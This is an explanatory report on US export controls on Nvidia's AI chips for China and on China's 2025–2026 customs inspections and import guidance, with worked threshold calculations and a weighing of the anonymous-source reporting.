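# China's customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips, October 2025

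## Nvidia's chips for China and the US rules that shaped them, 2022 to August 2025

Chinese customs officers began a campaign of port inspections for Nvidia AI chips in the autumn of 2025, according to the Financial Times article *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Chinese customs did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. The inspectors first targeted the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two processors that the US company Nvidia had made for China and deliberately weakened to comply with US export rules. By then the US government had been restricting exports of AI chips to China for three years, and the design of each chip closely followed the US limits in force at the time.

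### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The computation in a modern AI model is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers together and adding up the results. Developers use these chips for training and inference, which strain different parts of the hardware.

To train a model, developers repeatedly run huge amounts of text or images through it, measure its errors and adjust its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that hold what it has learned. One chip would take far too long, so developers link thousands. The speed of training then depends on how fast each chip can do arithmetic and how fast the chips can pass results to one another.

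Inference is running the finished model. A language model generates one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. The chip does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Inference speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second.

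Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, 70 gigabytes (GB) in all. The H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in 2023, moves 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. It can therefore read the whole model about 48 times a second, and 48 tokens a second is roughly the ceiling for a single user. Faster arithmetic would not raise it. (Serving many users at once changes the sum, because one pass over the weights then does work for all of them.)

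Governments try to control AI through these chips because both jobs need them in large numbers. The US justifies its controls mainly by pointing to military use. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a 2023 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, argued that advanced AI could improve military planning, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and could support surveillance by facial recognition. Chips are also easier to stop than models because they pass through manufacturers, sellers and customs, while anyone can send a finished model over the internet.

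Critics objected from the start that controls would help Chinese chipmakers. In the comments on the first US rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared concerns about an uneven playing field and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long made the same complaint as the constituent (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*).

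### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued its first rule on 7 October 2022. The entry for chips applied only to China and required a licence, with a presumption of denial in most cases, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The research newsletter SemiAnalysis explained that the entry covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more and its arithmetic speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800. The link-speed condition targeted large clusters, since, as Fortune (2023) noted, chips with fast links are best suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers.

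The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It slowed the A100's link from exactly 600 GB per second to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. Reuters found those figures on a Chinese distributor's website, according to its story in The Express Tribune. An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test", and the chip did comply with the rule as written. Nvidia revised the H100 in the same way to make the H800. SemiAnalysis judged the performance of both chips in actual AI work nearly identical to that of the originals, and estimated that hundreds of thousands had been shipped to China.

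BIS closed this route in October 2023, with a rule that took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped the link-speed condition, kept the 4,800 line for arithmetic and added a measure called performance density, which is arithmetic speed per square millimetre of silicon. Without a density test, a seller could split one forbidden chip into several smaller ones that each stay under the line. BIS also set lower tiers because some chips below the old line were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. The restrictions also depend on whether the seller designed or marketed the chip for data centres, according to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

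The A800 and H800 now appeared to be off limits. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the rule as a signal to chip designers not to make a high-performance chip for China at all, since the rules would eventually cover it too. But on 9 November, about three weeks after the announcement, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, including the H20.

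### The H20 worked through the formula

The 2023 rule measures arithmetic speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Datasheets already include it, so the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The formula includes bit length because short numbers take less work than long ones, and a chip typically handles twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time. In an example from BIS, a chip scores 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters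 must use the speed for dense grids of numbers and ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

The H20 can perform 296 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion with 16-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

296 × 8 = 2,368

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's listed 32-bit floating-point speed of 44 trillion operations per second gives a lower figure, 1,408, so its TPP is 2,368. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main limit.

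The rule also requires a figure for density. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. The article labels these as teraflops per die, which cannot be right, but they make sense as TPP per square millimetre. Dividing each chip's TPP by its density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both, as expected if the H20 is an H100 die with parts switched off. The match also suggests that 296 is the dense figure, which the rule calls for.

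| Paragraph of the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | Outside: TPP too low |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Outside: density too low |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Outside: TPP too low by 32 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Outside: density too low |

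The H20 comes closest to meeting the criteria in paragraph b.1. Its density lies inside that band, so only its TPP of 2,368 keeps it out, and another four trillion 8-bit operations per second would have brought it to 2,400. Wccftech, going by a benchmark entry, counts 78 active processing blocks on a die that has 144. The density limit explains the use of such a large die, because a chip with the H20's TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under a density of 3.2. A smaller and cheaper die of the same speed would have needed a licence, or at least a notification to BIS.

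None of these tests covered memory. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 GB against 80 GB) and reads it faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35). For the 70 GB model, this raises the maximum speed for a single user from 48 tokens a second to 57. Patel and colleagues wrote at the time that one of the new China chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20's links to other chips run at 900 GB per second, well above the 2022 limit that BIS had just abolished.

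The H20 may have uses beyond inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted H20 exports restricted, argued in April 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent had put H20s into a site for training a large model, and that this very probably broke US limits on supercomputers, according to a Reuters story on the brokerage site Fidelity (Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The allegation is technically plausible because enough slow chips with fast links can train a model, though at a higher cost.

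### The memory limits of April 2025 and the RTX Pro 6000D

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025).

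Nvidia's filing gave no numbers, but Intel gave some to its Chinese clients. According to The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, a chip would need a licence at 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB per second of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB per second for the two together. This is not quite consistent with Nvidia's account, because the H20's memory runs at 4,000 GB per second, and a chip could fall well short of "matching" it and still exceed the limits Intel gave. Nvidia's next product for China suggests that Intel's numbers were the ones that applied.

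That product was the RTX Pro 6000D, a reduced version of the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with memory bandwidth of about 1,790 GB per second. In May 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* predicted such a card, with the GDDR7 memory used in ordinary graphics cards instead of the faster stacked memory (HBM) that Nvidia had first planned. Nvidia published no formal specifications, but Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* puts the bandwidth at around 1,398 GB per second, just under 1,400.

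Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* describes a teardown that lends this some support. The card has four fewer memory chips than the original, a narrower connection to them, and 84 GB of memory instead of 96. Losing an eighth of the memory channels would by itself leave about 1,570 GB per second of bandwidth, so if the 1,398 figure is right, Nvidia must have slowed the remaining memory as well.

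The card also lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips, so cards working together may have to communicate through standard PCIe slots, at about 64 GB per second by Tom's Hardware's figures. This rules it out for most large-scale training. It is also modest at inference, generating at most about 20 tokens a second with the 70 GB model, roughly a third of the H20's maximum. The US rules of 2025 restricted memory, which the 2023 rules had left alone when they limited arithmetic performance.

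### Washington's first reversal

The April requirement left Nvidia with chips it had made for China and could no longer sell there. The company first warned of a $5.5 billion charge, then booked $4.5 billion for surplus stock and purchase commitments. For the quarter to 27 April, NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion before the requirement took effect and a further $2.5 billion that it had been unable to ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter.

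In July Nvidia announced that the Trump administration had lifted the ban, and introduced the RTX Pro 6000D at the same time. Gordon connects the change to a trade truce between the two countries. Nvidia still needed licences, however. NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a chapter of its annual report, dates these to August and limits them to certain H20 products and certain customers. Sales under the licences produced only about $60 million in revenue. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*, reports that Washington issued licences from July, but the company's own filing is the better source for the date.

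In a plan with little precedent, the administration said in August that it would let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of this share but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned in a filing that any such request could expose it to litigation and raise its costs. The company had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter it was reporting and left such sales out of its forecast for the next, but it said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues eased. The US government changed its policy again in December 2025, this time on a more powerful chip, the H200.

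### Export controls, import restrictions and smuggling

All of these US measures are export controls, through which the seller's government decides what may leave for a given country. With an import restriction, the buyer's government stops or limits goods at its own border, with or without a published rule. A US licence allows Nvidia to ship the chips but does not oblige China to let them in. Gordon reports that by August 2025 Chinese officials were already pressing local companies to stop buying them.

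"Smuggling" a chip into China can mean breaking US export rules, Chinese customs law or, if a banned chip is falsely declared, both. A trader who sends an H100 to China without a US licence breaks US law, but does not necessarily break Chinese customs law if they declare the chip correctly and pay the duty. According to the Financial Times, Chinese customs had done little to stop chip imports before the crackdown as long as importers paid. An importer who falsely declares a licensed H20 to save duty is smuggling under Chinese law, even though the export from the United States was legal.

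Four Chinese bodies were involved in what followed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and has a say over major investment. The customs administration inspects goods at the border, collects duty and pursues false declarations.

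## What unnamed sources reported about the port inspections and later import orders

Almost everything known about the port inspections comes from three people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times, which published their account on 10 October 2025. The newspaper specified the number of sources for some claims but not for others.

| Claim in the October article | People cited |
|---|---|
| Customs sent teams to major ports for strict checks on chip shipments | Three |
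| The checks began in order to stop orders of the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D | The same three |
| Officers later extended the checks to all advanced semiconductors | One |
| Some officials also looked for false declarations in past imports | Two |
| Customs coordinated the checks with the internet regulator, CAC | No number |
| Customs had earlier let chips in if importers paid the duty | No number |
| An investigation of the trading firm Tower Research was part of the campaign | No number |
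| Senior officials had judged domestic chips comparable to Nvidia's China-specific ones | No number |

A claim marked "No number" may still have a source, since reporters often drop the attribution for background or for something they covered in an earlier article. The missing attribution makes the claim harder to weigh.

The claim about teams at the ports has the most sources, but it is vague. The sources said the campaign began in the "past few weeks", which probably means the second half of September. The reporters named no port, quoted no written order and gave no count of officers or seizures. The article does not make clear whether officers were turning chips back or only reading the paperwork more closely.

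Reuters could not immediately verify the report and added no sources of its own on the inspections. Customs did not answer its questions, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to the Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

A single person told the Financial Times that officers had widened the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch smuggled high-end chips that breach US export controls. The Standard's version limits the wider checks to products that breach those controls, which would exclude legal chips. An earlier Reuters version, Deccan Chronicle's *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips*, keeps the original scope. Neither version mentions that the claim came from only one person.

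A campaign to protect Chinese chipmakers has a reason to stop both smuggled chips and licensed H20s, because either can replace a sale of a domestic chip. This may explain why Chinese officers would look for chips that break an American export rule, which they have no duty to enforce. No source gave this explanation, which is inferred from the campaign's reported aims.

### Old declarations, Tower Research and the $1 billion estimate

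The review of past declarations could matter more than its brief mention in the article suggests. Regulators had discouraged H20 purchases through private instructions rather than a published rule, so a company that had imported the chips openly and paid the duty had a good defence. But a false declaration counts as smuggling even for a licensed chip, so officers who found one in old paperwork could penalise the importer without a published ban.

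The article named one target of a customs investigation, the New York high-frequency trading firm Tower Research Capital. The Financial Times had reported the case a week earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*, customs was investigating whether processors and networking equipment that Tower had installed at the Shanghai Futures Exchange matched its declaration. Officials had not seized the hardware but told the firm to leave it in the server room until the investigation ended. Tower could face large fines and criminal charges.

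This fits the review of old declarations well. It is poor evidence of a crackdown on Nvidia, because the report did not identify the hardware, and high-frequency traders rely on highly specialised chips built or configured for trading. Tom's Hardware also suggested that the exchange wants no trader to have faster equipment than the rest, a motive unrelated to AI.

To illustrate how little customs had done before, the Financial Times cited its own estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's top chips had been smuggled into China in violation of US export controls and sold there in the three months from May 2025. The estimate comes from *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), which drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The most sought-after chip was the B200, which is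 far more powerful than the H20 and which Nvidia may not sell in China.

Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion. The figure is thus an estimate from deals that reporters could see, not from customs records. Reuters could not verify it. In BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025), Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products is inefficient, but did not dispute the amount.

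$1 billion is a little over a fifth of Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April. The contracts give this estimate stronger support than the claims about the ports have, but it covers the months before the inspections and doesn't show what officers later caught.

### Which chips CAC's September order covered

According to the October article, the inspections reinforced an order that CAC and other regulators had given in mid-September. They had told technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance and the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba, to stop ordering and testing "all Nvidia products", although the newspaper's September reporting does not support the word "all".

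The first version of the September story said that the instruction covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips. An excerpt in Slashdot's *China Tells Its Tech Companies To Stop Buying All of Nvidia's AI* includes that wording, but its next sentence mentions only the RTX Pro 6000D. The newspaper then removed "all", and Bloomberg corrected its summary of the story for the same reason on 17 September (*China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips*, 2025). The revised story, *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025), cites three people who described an instruction to end testing and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D.

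Later that day Bloomberg published an account from unnamed sources of its own, Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). They too named only the RTX Pro 6000D, and asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. Two newsrooms therefore had sources for the narrow order, which makes it better attested than the port inspections. (They may have spoken to some of the same people. With unnamed sources, nobody outside can check.)

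The October wording may be a mistake or a loose description of the order's effect. Wu and colleagues reported that regulators had already warned companies in August against buying the H20, asking them to justify choosing it over domestic products. The RTX Pro 6000D was then the last product Nvidia could sell in China in significant volumes. Together, the August guidance and an order against that chip covered nearly everything a large Chinese AI company could legally buy from Nvidia in bulk.

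The crackdown still left some Nvidia products alone. In August 2025, Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card made to fit the US limits, and Chinese AI companies began using it in place of stronger chips. According to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, import permits for the card ended on 15 May 2026, eight months after CAC's order. This suggests that the order did not ban every Nvidia product, but the comparison is imperfect because CAC gave its order to particular companies, while a permit system applies to any importer.

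Reports also differ on how much business the September order stopped. The Financial Times and Bloomberg reported that several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds. Reuters had reported only lukewarm demand, with some major firms choosing not to order. Both accounts could be true of different companies. People who spoke to Wu and colleagues said that companies told their server suppliers to stop testing and verification immediately after hearing from CAC.

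### The motives that sources gave

The main motive given in these reports is a judgement in Beijing that Chinese chips had caught up with those Nvidia could sell in China. In September, one person said that regulators had summoned the chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon, along with Alibaba and the search company Baidu, which also design chips, and had them report how their products compared with Nvidia's China-specific chips. The person said the regulators concluded that the Chinese processors were as good or better. The October article attributes the same judgement to "senior officials in Beijing" but does not give the number of sources.

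All the companies at those meetings made chips that would compete with Nvidia's, and the source did not mention independent tests. People in engineering operations at Chinese technology firms told Reuters that Nvidia's chips perform better. But they seem to have meant Nvidia's chips in general, which does not necessarily contradict a comparison with two deliberately weakened products.

Wu and colleagues also quoted an industry insider who said there was a "top-level consensus" that domestic supply would be enough. Chinese chipmakers were aiming to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026. An executive at one of the technology companies recalled earlier hopes that Nvidia's supply would return if relations improved, but said the companies were now fully committed to building a domestic system. Neither speaker appears to have been an official, so their accounts are good evidence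 of what regulators told their companies but weaker evidence of the regulators' reasons.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* mentions sources who instead saw the pressure against the H20 as leverage in trade talks with Washington. Beijing could have had both motives, and a restriction that exists only as private instructions is easy to withdraw as part of a deal.

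### Data centres in November, the H200 in January

On 5 November 2025 Reuters cited two sources as saying that government guidance required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025)). Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case, according to the fuller text in LexisNexis' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. The guidance went further than customs checks could, since it also affected chips that had already been legally imported and installed.

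The next restriction concerned the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20. Washington had said in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the chip, and formally approved them in the week of 12 January 2026. The technology news site The Information first reported that Chinese officials had asked companies to suspend H200 purchases while they considered the terms, possibly including a fixed ratio of domestic chips to Nvidia chips. A week later, Liu's *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances* cited two people with direct knowledge who described a stricter policy, under which the government would approve purchases only in special cases such as university research.

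Reuters then reported that customs authorities had told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* cites three people briefed on the matter. Officials had also called in technology companies on 13 January and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. "Customs agents" could mean port officers, but in trade it often means the private brokers who file declarations for importers. If the authorities were briefing brokers, they were trying to keep shipments from setting out, and few might have reached port officers.

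One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". None of the sources could tell Reuters whether it was a formal ban or a temporary measure, and the authorities had given no reasons. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders. Customs, the industry ministry and the planning agency NDRC had not responded by publication. The accounts from Reuters and The Information are consistent, since one of Reuters' sources also knew of talks about exemptions for research and universities.

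The judgement reported in September cannot explain the January order, because regulators had compared domestic chips with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters noted that the H200 is considered far more efficient than Huawei's Ascend 910C for training large models. It left open whether Beijing wanted to keep orders for domestic chipmakers even where their products were worse, was bargaining, or had not yet decided.

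The same story dates Beijing's de facto block on H20 sales to around August 2025. If that is right, guidance to buyers had already stopped most of the H20 trade before customs sent officers to the ports, and the inspections were meant to catch the rest.

About two weeks after the order, Beijing seemed to reverse it. Three people told Reuters that China had approved its first H200 imports, and two of them put the total for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at more than 400,000 chips (LexisNexis' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*). The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reported that none had shipped by May. The sources may have been right about the approval, but it had conditions attached and did not reliably indicate how many chips would enter China.

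In May 2026 the Financial Times cited two sources, as well as a document confirming that the RTX 5090D V2 was on a customs list of banned goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The document makes this the best-supported of the reported border measures. Global Trade Alert's database entry, *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026), still uses the word "reportedly" and classes the legal instrument as unclear. It gives the start date as 20 May, the day of the press report, while The Next Web gives 15 May.

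### Approval case by case from the summer of 2026

The Information reported on 8 July that Beijing would let its largest AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s. According to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), the companies could buy fewer than 200,000 chips in all, less than half of what they had requested, and use them only for training. They would have to use Chinese processors for inference, keep sensitive material such as customer information off the Nvidia chips, and explain why a domestic chip would not do. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, cited one source who confirmed the plan to allow limited purchases.

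The split between training and inference matched what companies were already doing. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) cites an August Financial Times report that companies increasingly ran finished models on domestic chips but that most still trained them on Nvidia's. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told Feng's newspaper that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap in the near term. Under the reported terms, Chinese chipmakers would keep the inference business, and Nvidia would supply chips only for training, where it was hardest to replace.

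Chinese buyers now needed the NDRC to approve each purchase separately, after Washington had licensed the sale (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). The August report cited two people as saying that the first small deliveries had reached the mainland. It added that regulators wanted companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, and would let them use the chips in Hong Kong, which lies beyond the mainland's customs border. Reuters could not immediately verify this report either (The Standard, 2026).

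The Financial Times put the US limit at 100,000 chips per company, but The Next Web pointed out that earlier coverage gave 75,000 and that no source had documented a change. Goel's article contains both numbers. The discrepancy concerns American licences and does not discredit the unnamed sources' account of events in China, but it is a reason to treat the other figures in the Financial Times report as approximate.

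In September 2026, The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) reported that another agency, the industry ministry, had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy, and had signalled that it might allow the purchases. The 5500 was a new Nvidia workstation chip within the US limits, similar to the RTX Pro 6000D, for which CAC had told ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their orders a year before. By October those two companies and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the new cards, according to Reuters (BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026)). Earlier orders for Nvidia's H200 had not always led to imports, so these might not either.

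The H200 remained restricted. On 6 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that China had let in some of the chips in recent months but had not yet approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Three of the people said small quantities were also arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes. The industry ministry and the NDRC did not respond to requests for comment.

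## What Chinese and US authorities have said and done on the record

Two Chinese regulators took public action against Nvidia in the weeks before the port inspections. Neither action restricted imports or relied on customs law. The American record is much fuller because the US government published the terms on which Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in January 2026, and Congress later questioned the official in charge and Nvidia's chief executive.

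### CAC's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over security risks in the H20, which Washington had agreed earlier that month to let the company sell again. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Chinese regulators often issue such summonses, which require a company to respond but do not stop it from selling.

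CAC based its suspicions on American statements. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, CAC wrote that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also wrote that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would indeed have required location checks, but lawmakers would have had little reason to demand a feature that the chips already had. CAC did not name the experts or publish any test of an H20, although Chinese companies owned many of them.

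Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). The denial is weak evidence that no backdoor exists, because a company would also deny a real one.

Private guidance came at about the same time. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. That emphasis fits a real worry about security, but it does not explain CAC's private order in September against the RTX Pro 6000D, since the July summons concerned only the H20.

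### SAMR and the Mellanox conditions

The antitrust case goes back to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment for data centres. The companies signed the deal in March 2019, and SAMR approved it in April 2020 with seven conditions, according to Ni's article *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Under these conditions, Nvidia may not force Chinese customers to buy its AI chips and Mellanox's equipment as a bundle, or give worse prices, service or software to customers who buy them separately. It must also keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

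SAMR announced its investigation on 9 December 2024. On 15 September 2025 it published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 conditions, and said it would investigate further. The statement, which Zhitong relayed in *State Administration for Market Regulation* (2025), did not specify which condition Nvidia had broken or how.

Chan (2025) noted in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* that the finding came out during a week of US-China trade talks. SAMR may have chosen the date for that reason, but it had opened the investigation nine months earlier, so it did not invent the case for the talks.

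Nvidia has told investors in its filings that Chinese regulators are investigating whether complying with US export controls discriminates unfairly against customers in China. US law bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, while the Mellanox conditions bar it from treating Chinese customers worse than others. If SAMR decides that complying with the US controls is unfair discrimination, Nvidia cannot satisfy both governments unless Washington relaxes its rules or SAMR relaxes the conditions.

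If SAMR's complaint is that Nvidia supplies China too little or on worse terms, the case also seems at odds with the import restrictions, since other Chinese agencies were telling customers not to buy even what Nvidia could supply. SAMR has not publicly explained how the two fit together.

### No published import rule

By early December 2026, nobody had pointed to a published Chinese rule against importing the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D or the H200. The closest is the customs list that names the RTX 5090D V2 gaming card, and the list became known through a document described in the press.

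Customs officers can inspect a shipment without such a rule. Under China's Customs Law as it stood in 2025, importers must declare goods truthfully. Officers may open and examine the goods, read and copy contracts and invoices, and detain anything they suspect is part of a smuggling operation. They may also audit an importer's books for three years after releasing ordinary goods, which would allow the review of past declarations that sources described to the Financial Times.

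Under the law, an inaccurate declaration can lead to a fine. Deliberately deceiving customs to evade duty, an import ban or a licence requirement is smuggling, which is a crime in serious cases.

These powers cover everything specific that the October report described. They do not obviously allow officers to turn back an H20 if the importer has declared it correctly and paid what is due. To do that, customs would normally rely on an import ban or a licensing requirement, and China's Foreign Trade Law provides for public lists of goods subject to either. Officers could still get much the same result by inspecting shipments slowly.

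In public, Chinese officials criticised US limits on chip sales but hardly mentioned China's own limits on chip imports. When reporters asked about the September order, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not confirm it and spoke about keeping global supply chains stable. In July 2025, the commerce ministry had answered a question about the H20 by urging Washington to lift more of its trade restrictions. A year later, Beijing was still criticising American limits on chip sales as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

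A government can loosen an unpublished restriction without notice, as officials seem to have done with the H200 in January 2026. It can also apply the restriction more strictly to a state enterprise than to a private company, or trade it away in talks without having admitted it existed.

Unpublished guidance is also harder to challenge, because a complainant first has to prove that it exists. Such guidance can still violate trade law. In 1988, a panel under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, ruled that Japan's informal guidance to its semiconductor exporters amounted to an illegal restriction. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised to enforce only trade measures that it had published.

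Importers bear most of the burden. They may learn what the restriction covers only when customs stops a shipment, and they have no text to show a supplier, no set procedure for an exemption and no clear decision to appeal. Cautious companies will probably avoid some purchases that officials would have allowed. Sellers have the same difficulty. NVIDIA disclosed in its annual report that it had a US licence for small quantities of H200s but did not yet know whether China would allow any imports.

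### The H200 licence and the detour through the United States

On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security put it into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The chips still need a licence, but officials now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it.

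The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is 15,832, and its memory runs at 4,800 GB per second. A much lower ceiling would have been enough for it. AMD advertises 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the MI325X:

2,615 × 8 = 20,920

BIS therefore seems to have set the limit to fit AMD's chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which exceeds the limit.

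To qualify for the case-by-case review, the seller has to certify several things:

- Exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The computing power of the chips sent to China will be at most half of what US customers have received in the same product since its launch. If Americans had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000.
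- The chips are not for military use, and the buyer screens its own customers to keep military users from reaching them over the internet.
- A cloud company that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory will check the chips in the United States before they leave.

The press has reported caps of 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company. The rule sets no limit per buyer, so these caps, if real, must come from the individual licences.

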